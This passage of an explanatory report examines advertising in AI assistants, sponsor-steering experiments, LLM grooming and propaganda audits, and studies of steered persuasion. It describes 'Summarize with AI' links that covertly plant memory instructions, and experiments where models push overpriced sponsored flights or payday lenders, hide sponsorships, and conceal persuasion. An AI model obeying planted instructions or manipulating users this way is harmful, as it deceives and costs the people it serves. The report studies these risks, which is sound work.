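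How often ChatGPT shows an ad depends heavily on the question. In Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, about one in five questions that opened a new conversation brought up an ad. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reported the marketing firm Evertune's count of ads in 13% of more than 400,000 responses in the spring. Later in the year, Evertune tested shopping questions with phrases such as "best deals" and found ads in 72% of responses, according to its *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*. Evertune sells services to advertisers. The three tests used different questions, so they do not show how quickly advertising grew.

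As OpenAI describes them, none of these formats lets payment affect the answer. But OpenAI says in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* that it will explore ways for businesses to reach consumers "in more native ways". In advertising, a native ad is one that looks like the material around it. OpenAI may have meant something else, but such an ad would be hard to reconcile with its promise to keep ads visually separate.

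### Who sees the ads

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses the first detailed audit of ads on ChatGPT. The three published the underlying study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

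Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 in median household income. If this relationship held across the whole range, the reductions would compound, and an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have a little over a third of the odds. The researchers found no significant link with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

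The researchers could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have wanted poorer customers, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The pattern is not evidence that OpenAI targets poor people on purpose. It may well be stronger among real users, because people with more money can buy a plan without ads.

The audit also found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, which supports OpenAI's statements about labelling. It does not establish whether the answers were independent of advertising, because a record of the ads below an answer can't show what the answer would have been if nobody had advertised.

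### What other companies have decided

Google sells ads above, below and, in some countries, inside its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Search Engine Land reported that Google's Gemini assistant had no sponsored items in spring 2026, but that the company had not ruled them out. Microsoft places ads below the answers in Copilot and uses the whole conversation to choose them. The ads are labelled and separated from the answers, but Qiu and Mei note that an "ad voice" introduces each one by explaining its connection to the conversation.

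Perplexity began selling suggested follow-up questions to advertisers in November 2024, but had given up advertising by August 2026. It still lets people buy products through its answers, and it says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. As of May 2026, Meta had not disclosed any paid placement in Meta AI's replies, but it may use people's conversations with the assistant to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms, such as Instagram.

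xAI's stated plan came closest to selling the answer. In August 2025 Musk said that advertisers could pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, according to the website of Chris Ungureanu. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of such a product in May 2026, so it is unclear whether xAI ever introduced it.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and unrequested product placements. It promoted this difference in a Super Bowl campaign with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Like OpenAI's promise, this is one company's voluntary policy, and Anthropic benefits from the comparison. Anthropic's promise is easier to check in one respect, because a single sponsored link in Claude would break it. The promise does not cover an assistant that a travel site builds on Anthropic's model, because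 the site writes the system prompt.

### The overpriced flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when an operator asks them to favour sponsors. The researchers set up 23 models from seven families as assistants on an imaginary flight-booking site. The system prompt said that the site had deals with certain airlines, and it encouraged but did not require the model to prioritise them. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules, of which the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline could not explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

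Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Larger models served the customer better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, so greater capability does not reliably help.

The customer's occupation also changed the advice. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers with privileged jobs and 49% of the time to disadvantaged ones. Letting a model reason before it answered tended to widen this gap. In the audit, ChatGPT's ads went more to poorer accounts, but an ad system selected who saw the ad box, whereas in the flight tests the model itself recommended the more expensive flight.

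To find out what drove the recommendations, the researchers told the models the customer's wealth, which they varied from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission, which they varied from 1% to 20%. They then estimated how much each recommendation depended on a fixed bias towards the sponsor, the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and the commission in dollars. Most models had a considerable fixed bias, and recommended the expensive flight less when the extra cost was larger relative to the customer's wealth. Their response to the commission was less consistent. It seems that a sentence in the prompt was enough to produce the favouritism, and that the size of the commission hardly mattered.

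A plain instruction to consider only the customer made many models more helpful, but not all of them. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An operator that wanted to be fair would have to test its assistant instead of assuming the instruction had worked.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and every model did so at least sometimes. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stops, but the answers misled by omission. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least willing to recommend the sponsored flight in the first experiment, left out the sponsorship almost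 every time. An operator could add a label itself, but if it relied on the model to disclose the sponsorship, most customers would not learn of it.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten freely downloadable models and two of OpenAI's. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and only three of the twelve exceeded half. GPT-4o did so in 45% of trials, whereas the original results implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had since changed the model. They also found three faults in their own first attempt, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the general finding that a gentle hint from the operator sways many models much of the time. However, when customers first asked for a neutral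 comparison table, the models almost never recommended the sponsored flight.

That request would not have protected people from a harmful sponsor. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of trials where one was relevant to the question. In the repetition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders to a customer in financial distress in all 200 trials. However, the researchers counted promotions by searching for names and phrases, so the total could include an occasional warning about the lenders.

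Wu and colleagues put the sponsorship into the system prompt, so their results are evidence of how little an operator would have to do to make an assistant promote a product in its answers. The operator needs no auction and no special training, and the instruction can be phrased as a polite suggestion. The results are not evidence about ChatGPT's own ads, which OpenAI says stay out of the answer.

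### Money and the case for ads

Assistants are expensive to run. Burch puts OpenAI's projected infrastructure costs at $1.4 trillion over a decade, or $140 billion a year. Within six weeks of launch, ads in ChatGPT were reportedly bringing in revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million, less than a thousandth of that yearly cost. To cover much more of it, OpenAI would have to sell far more ads or make each one more valuable. Advertisers value an ad more when it is more likely to change what somebody buys, and a recommendation in the assistant's own words might do that better than a separate box underneath the answer.

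There is still a good case for ads. They give people who cannot afford a subscription access to a better assistant, and a student with $800 for a laptop may prefer an ad to another monthly bill. Qiu and Mei also point out that people have limited attention and may benefit when a system shows them a relevant product. Small, lesser-known companies could gain too. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites a measurement firm's report that 93% of the visitors ChatGPT's ads sent to Portland Leather were new to the company. This figure fits the claim that ads help people discover things, although OpenAI chose which results to publicise and new customers are not necessarily better served.

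An ad in a labelled box can pay for free access and introduce users to a small business without changing the assistant's advice. These benefits therefore support the arrangement OpenAI says it has, which keeps ads separate from answers. The case for ads becomes much weaker if that separation fails.

### Can outsiders check the promise?

Asking the assistant about its ads doesn't help. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that ChatGPT gave a wrong account of its own ads in the first week of the test, which OpenAI admitted. Comparing free accounts with ad-free ones is better but still inconclusive, because the two may run different models. Even if ChatGPT recommended advertisers more often than other companies, that wouldn't prove much, because companies that advertise heavily tend to be well known and ChatGPT might have recommended them anyway.

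Qiu and Mei offer a definition that shows what a proper test would need. They define commercial influence as the difference between the probability that the assistant recommends a product when somebody has intervened on its behalf and the probability when nobody has:

influence = P(recommendation with the intervention) − P(recommendation without it)

Both probabilities must refer to the same user and the same question. An outsider could estimate them for an ordinary ad campaign. OpenAI opened a self-service system for buying ads in May, so a researcher could work with a small advertiser, switch its campaign on and off at random, and ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions throughout. OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare regions to measure whether ads increase sales, and a similar design could measure whether ads change answers. If the assistant normally recommended the product 20%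 of the time, the researcher would need roughly 1,100 answers with the campaign on and as many with it off to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Collecting that many is feasible, since Evertune asked ChatGPT almost 4,000 questions a day for four weeks.

This would test whether buying an ad makes ChatGPT's answers more favourable to the advertiser, but not whether advertising had changed the model for everyone. Suppose OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one whose users clicked on more ads. That version might turn conversations towards shopping a little more often, even though no advertiser had paid to change its answers. Switching off one ad campaign would not remove this tendency, and the version without it would never have been released for comparison. There is no evidence that OpenAI has chosen a version this way, and doing so would go against its fifth principle.

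To check for a tilt like that, someone would have to see the training data, the ratings, and the company's reasons for choosing one version over another. The CIPPIC essay recommends a law requiring independent audits and a technical separation between the advertising system and the part that writes answers. OpenAI could also invite such an audit without waiting for a law. It would have a commercial reason to, since an advertiser gains little from appearing beside advice that people suspect was paid for.

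## Planting claims in the material assistants learn from and read

A laptop maker can try to get its laptop recommended without buying an ad from OpenAI, by publishing text for assistants to find. A government can try to spread a story the same way. Neither needs access to the model or the consent of the company that runs it.

### Training data, search results and hidden instructions

Text published on the web today may become training data for a future model. A phrase generally affects a model more if it appears on thousands of pages than on one, so a propagandist has reason to repeat a claim on many sites that look unrelated. The method is slow and uncertain, because the next model may be months away and the developer's filters may discard the text, and the propagandist has no easy way to find out whether they did. But if a model does learn the claim, taking down the pages does not remove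 it from the model.

A claim planted on a web page can influence an assistant that searches the web within hours, because the assistant may read the page as soon as the search engine has indexed it. The publisher can check the effect by asking the assistant a question. The influence ends when the page drops out of the search results or the developer blocks the site.

Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of slanted material so that language models learn it in training or retrieve it in searches. Because the term covers both, people sometimes mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. For example, an assistant that cites a false article has retrieved it in a search, which is not evidence that anyone has altered its training.

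An assistant can weigh an ordinary planted claim against other sources. Attackers use prompt injection to try to bypass that step, by putting instructions in a page or a link for what the assistant should answer or store in its memory for later.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating his ranking, according to the parts of his report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI — In Simple Ways — To Spread Misinformation*. Claude did not repeat it. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating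 glory* that the experiment began with a tip about manipulating AI tools.

Germain had picked a data void, a question on which little reliable material exists. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's record of searches for the topic was a flat line. Since nobody had been asking the question, nobody else had answered it, and an assistant that searched for an answer found a single page that matched perfectly. The assistant could have replied that its only source was the winner's own website. Microsoft researchers described data voids years ago as a weakness of search engines, but a search engine shows users whose website it is before they read the claim.

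An article declaring one laptop the best for students would compete with many reviews, so the same 20 minutes of work would probably achieve nothing. But commercial data voids are common, because most products are obscure. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, showed Germain that Google's AI Overviews had repeated a manufacturer's false claim that its cannabis gummies were "free from side effects".

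Newly invented news also starts out in a data void, because nobody has yet had a reason to deny it. Lily Ray, who works for a marketing agency, blogged about a made-up update to Google's search algorithm and wrote that engineers had finished it between slices of leftover pizza. ChatGPT and Google soon repeated the story, including the detail about the pizza.

An assistant can lack good sources on a question even when good reporting exists. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block the software that AI companies use to collect pages. State media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. The newspapers' restrictions make commercial sense, but they leave the assistant with a worse selection of sources than a subscriber has.

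An industry has grown up around getting content into AI answers, which it calls generative engine optimisation. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025. Much of what they do is harmless. If a laptop maker publishes accurate specifications in a form that software can easily read, a student asking an assistant about laptops gets a better answer. But the maker could use the same skills to steer the answer, by publishing a "best laptops" list under another name with its own model at the top.

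### Instructions behind a helpful button

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were using these buttons to covertly add a second request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its security researchers collected 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests told the assistant to remember whole passages of marketing copy.

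An assistant that obeys the planted sentence treats it as the user's own preference. The effect could resemble that of the sponsor line in the flight-booking experiment, except that here the company hides the instruction from the operator as well as the customer. Suppose the student clicks such a button on a laptop maker's blog in March and asks for a recommendation in August. By then the student has probably forgotten the click. Most assistants let users inspect and delete memories, but the student would first have to suspect that one had been planted.

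Microsoft also warns that many of these sites have comment sections. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may also rely on the comments strangers post there.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many succeeded. It says only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. The number of attempts is still evidence about motive. Free tools that add these buttons to a website promise to build "presence in AI memory", and dozens of ordinary companies evidently saw nothing wrong with using them.

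### The Pravda network and the first audits

The most studied case of suspected LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that Moscow-based operators run in dozens of languages. The sites do no reporting and instead republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to *AI and Data Voids* by McKenzie Sadeghi (2025) of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that the network had about 182 domains covering 74 countries.

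Estimates of its output vary widely. An American research group estimated more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year, and thought the true number was higher, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). UTS puts it at around 155 a day, so the two figures almost certainly count different things.

There is good evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence AI models. Sadeghi reports that at a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now makes propaganda in Russia, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, they contain a plan to create imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and fake think tanks that would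 shape what AI systems later "know" about the war in Ukraine. None of this shows that the efforts work. Dougan has also boasted that his websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI, but people who sell influence for a living have good reason to exaggerate it.

In the first widely cited test, published in March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, about 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*).

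After a Russian attack on Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, for example, Russian state media falsely announced that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces to fly F-16s. Denmark's defence command told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor, but several chatbots reported his death as fact. But when NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which journalists had covered exhaustively, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

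Later in 2025 the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published a critique, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* According to the critique, NewsGuard had not released its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and had used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The critique also says NewsGuard counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

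The researchers then ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each city, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were among the sources of 34 answers, and only four of those used the site to back up a falsehood. About a third of the others presented it as one side of a set of "conflicting reports", which gave it undue credibility.

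The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions. Fourteen were in answers to questions taken from NewsGuard, and 20 were in answers to questions the researchers wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda should have turned up in answers to all sorts of questions, so they concluded that data voids explain the results better than grooming.

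That reasoning counts against the idea that Russia has changed how the models describe the war in general. It is a less convincing case against grooming altogether, because planted articles have the least competition on narrow questions. Whoever invented Jepp Hansen created a data void and filled it at the same time. Even the critique allows for artificial voids, and Sadeghi also describes the pilot as a data void. The two sides mostly agree about how a false claim gets into an answer, but disagree about how often an ordinary user would come across one.

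Blocking the network's websites is not enough to keep Russian falsehoods out of chatbots' answers. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda, but NewsGuard found them repeating such falsehoods from other unreliable sites. A propagandist can also make one source look like many. At the British think tank Demos, Miller led a study of how five models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation. The models cited its content through 437 different links, and nearly all the pages the researchers examined gave AI companies' software unlimited permission to copy their text. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate.

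### The larger tests of 2026

NewsGuard's next major test, with the American broadcaster NPR, produced a more favourable result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers turned each into a neutral question and a leading one, and in mid-July they put all 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise. Overall, the chatbots rejected the falsehoods in about three-quarters of their answers.

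An answer counted as a rejection only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore includes muddled answers. When Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

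NPR also put the same questions to ordinary search engines. It counted a page of search results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a comparable standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. On these questions, someone who switched from a chatbot to ordinary search to avoid foreign propaganda would have been somewhat more likely to find nothing that contradicted it. Google, whose AI Overviews rejected most of the falsehoods, objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use.

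In December 2026, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) described a much larger study that Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University had just published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They thought earlier audits had overstated the problem, mainly because those audits were too small. Their software generated questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

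Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. They occasionally cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often. These results are the best available evidence on how often the problem occurs, because nobody chose the questions one by one and there are enough answers that random variation matters little.

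### Why the figures differ

The choice of questions probably matters most. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked chatbots about the war using neutral, biased and manipulative wording. The Insider reports that the chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to manipulative ones. The chatbots and scoring were the same throughout, so the wording alone more than doubled the rate. Subject matter had at least as large an effect. The rate was 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO, but 10% or less for questions about war crimes and refugees.

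Good models can produce alarming results when an audit tests them only on data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) built its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

This is compatible with Greene and Shapiro's figure of less than 10%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one question in ten falls into a data void and that models repeat the false claim 70% of the time there but only 2% of the time elsewhere. The overall rate is then

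0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 2% = 8.8%

An assistant can therefore have a low average error rate and still give mostly wrong answers on a particular subject. Anyone who wants to plant a claim will look for such a subject.

GDI's headline figures make Claude and Mistral look equally bad, but Mistral misled the reader much more often. The figures don't show this because GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even when the answer doesn't present it as true. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral once answered simply that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted both as repeating the claim, though Claude's answer would have served a reader quite well. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly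 20% and 34% of all 128 answers.

Even a single model can give different answers to the same question. When GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as settled fact. An auditor who asks only once may record any of these answers. The Misinformation Review researchers therefore repeated every question. Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons, against 3 to 4% for the other three chatbots.

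Audit results also depend heavily on which models are included. In the same study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot and Grok did so in 3.8% of theirs in Switzerland. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller products such as You.com and Pi, which later audits left out. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian test of 60 models in which Anthropic's ranked highest and Mistral's newest model ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model, also made by Anthropic, scored the answers. Experts had checked its scoring, but a ranking from a different judge would still be useful. Greene and Shapiro found that no model was best overall. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

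The tests were also run at different times, and developers react to publicity. When a UTS researcher tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot in November 2025, both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. Microsoft's search engine stopped generating AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with the company. Such fixes provide little evidence of how a product will handle new falsehoods. The change from 33% repeated in 2025 to 75% rejected in 2026 does not prove that chatbots improved either, because NewsGuard and NPR used new claims, fewer chatbots and a different scoring system. Establishing a trend would require repeating the same kind of test regularly, which Greene and Shapiro designed their software to make possible.

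### What the audits leave open

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask the questions that assistants fail on. The audits measure how assistants answer when someone asks about Volnoye, but perhaps hardly anyone does. The companies could settle this by publishing aggregated figures on what users ask about, as the Misinformation Review researchers suggest. Without those figures, outsiders can't use a failure rate to estimate how many people have been misled.

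It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from retrieval and how much from training. Citations do not always show everything an assistant read, and GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without leaving citations. In a small trial, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites might have carried the same story, or the model might have already learned it in training, but 34 answers are too few to rule out an effect from the list.

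Studies disagree about how much the language of a question matters. NewsGuard found in January 2025 that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and Euronews (2026) reports that a seven-question study by Policy Genome also found that language affected how much propaganda appeared in the answers. But ISD found only a small difference between the five languages it tested. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 in French and German. These languages all have plenty of journalism. Other tests that Sadeghi cites found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and Norwegian, where a few hundred planted articles make up a larger share of the available material.

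### State media in the training data

The best evidence that outsiders' text can change a model through training comes from ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) combines six studies, most of them about China. The researchers first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for five-word sequences that also appear in articles the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Newspapers and websites across China reprint official articles, so a collection that samples the web picks up many copies.

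The researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether the models could complete them. A model that can finish such a phrase has probably seen it in training, perhaps many times. The models completed the phrases 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text.

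*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes an experiment by Waight and colleagues to test whether this material changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, additional training and compared the effects of three sets of text: scripted state articles, other articles from state-controlled media, and general web pages. They then asked the original and retrained models about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 documents of state-coordinated media, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to nearly 80% of questions in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect carried over to other languages and was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

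This experiment shows that state media can slant a model, but not how much they slant ChatGPT or Claude. Llama 2 is small and old by current standards, and the researchers added the documents at the end of training. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other words, and post-training would follow.

The commercial models nonetheless showed the pattern expected from the experiment. Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions from real users and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

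The last study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable models' answers about its government were in that language than in English. Where the press was free, answers in the two languages differed little. This is a correlation, and state media need not explain all of it. Where criticising the government is dangerous, private citizens also write about it more kindly, and models learn from their writing too. But censorship and state media both result from government control, so a government that controls the press would benefit either way.

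The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, repeated them on newer models and found that across 38 countries, less press freedom tended to go with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model he tested was still more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, and the newer models had memorised more state media. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages. Its training data may not be the only reason, because its developer has to follow China's rules on output.

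Most of these articles were presumably written to persuade people in China, long before anyone thought of influencing a chatbot. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a further reason to control the press, because what they publish at home can affect answers from American models. Fact-checking articles can enter training data in the same way, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others have found that they may then greatly improve a model's answers about false claims, NPR reports. But someone has to write those articles in a language and a place where developers can collect them, and few people in countries without a free press can do so.

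## How steered assistants change purchases and opinions

The flight-booking experiments and the propaganda audits recorded how assistants answered, but not whether anybody acted on the answers. To test this, researchers have given some people a steered assistant and others an ordinary one, and compared what they chose or believed afterwards. The effects are large when people set out to discuss the product or policy the assistant favours, but much smaller when the subject has to come up by itself.

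### Choosing an eBook

The most informative test of steered purchases is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Of the books it showed participants, their software secretly designated a random fifth as sponsored.

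Some participants used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books first. The rest talked to an assistant that ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. For each search, it showed five books in a swipeable row, again with the sponsored one first. The assistant had four versions. One described every book neutrally, and the researchers told the other three to persuade people to take the sponsored book. In one of these three, they also warned participants and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored". In another, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

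| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping the book once told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Assistant, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
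| Assistant told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Because the software picked the sponsored books at random, they were on average as good as the others and suited the participants just as well. People who took no notice of the promotion would therefore still have ended up with a sponsored book 20% of the time, and only the excess over 20% is evidence of steering. Suppose that a share *s* of participants always followed the promotion and everyone else ignored it. For the assistant told to persuade,

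s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.612

which gives *s* ≈ 0.51. On this simple model, persuasion decided the choice for about half of the participants. The same sum gives about a quarter for the assistant that concealed its aim and 3% for the search page, where the result could easily be chance.

Placement alone did little, probably because it gave nobody a reason to want the book. A participant looking for a crime novel could glance at all five descriptions in a few seconds and pick the most appealing one. Position might matter more for phone chargers, since there are hundreds of nearly identical ones. Real advertisers also pay to appear where their product is relevant, an advantage these sponsored books didn't have. Replacing the search page with a conversation also made no significant difference until the researchers told the model to persuade.

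The persuading models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and nearly always praised it more warmly. But the best predictors of a sponsored choice were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them too flatly to make anyone curious. Tying the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes also predicted success. Demonstrably false praise was rare. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the experiment can't prove that the tactics caused the choices, but the pattern fits the earlier worry about omission. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

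### What participants noticed, and what they did when told

To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The accuracy figures in the table are the share of those books that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuading assistant, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80% of the time. Most people failed to identify the sponsored books because they didn't suspect any bias. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, saw a similar pattern when they showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies side by side. Participants readily flagged a commercial agenda when they perceived one, but often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour.

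The labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that labels do nothing, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 12 points, and the researchers ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. But the labels clearly left most of the effect in place.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions, and the researchers infer that persuasion produced real conviction. But most people may have barely cared, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so a promoted title was unlikely to be bad. It would be harder to persuade people to buy a sponsored flight at twice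 the price, and this experiment does not show how many would.

The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The labelled group reacted as strongly as the others, although it had known about the sponsorship from the start. Perhaps participants had read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without realising that the assistant's advice was part of the promotion. The debriefing also described the study as one about manipulation, which may have annoyed people by itself. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the eBooks and paid out the prices instead, but nobody knew this while the experiment was running.)

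### Advertisements written into replies

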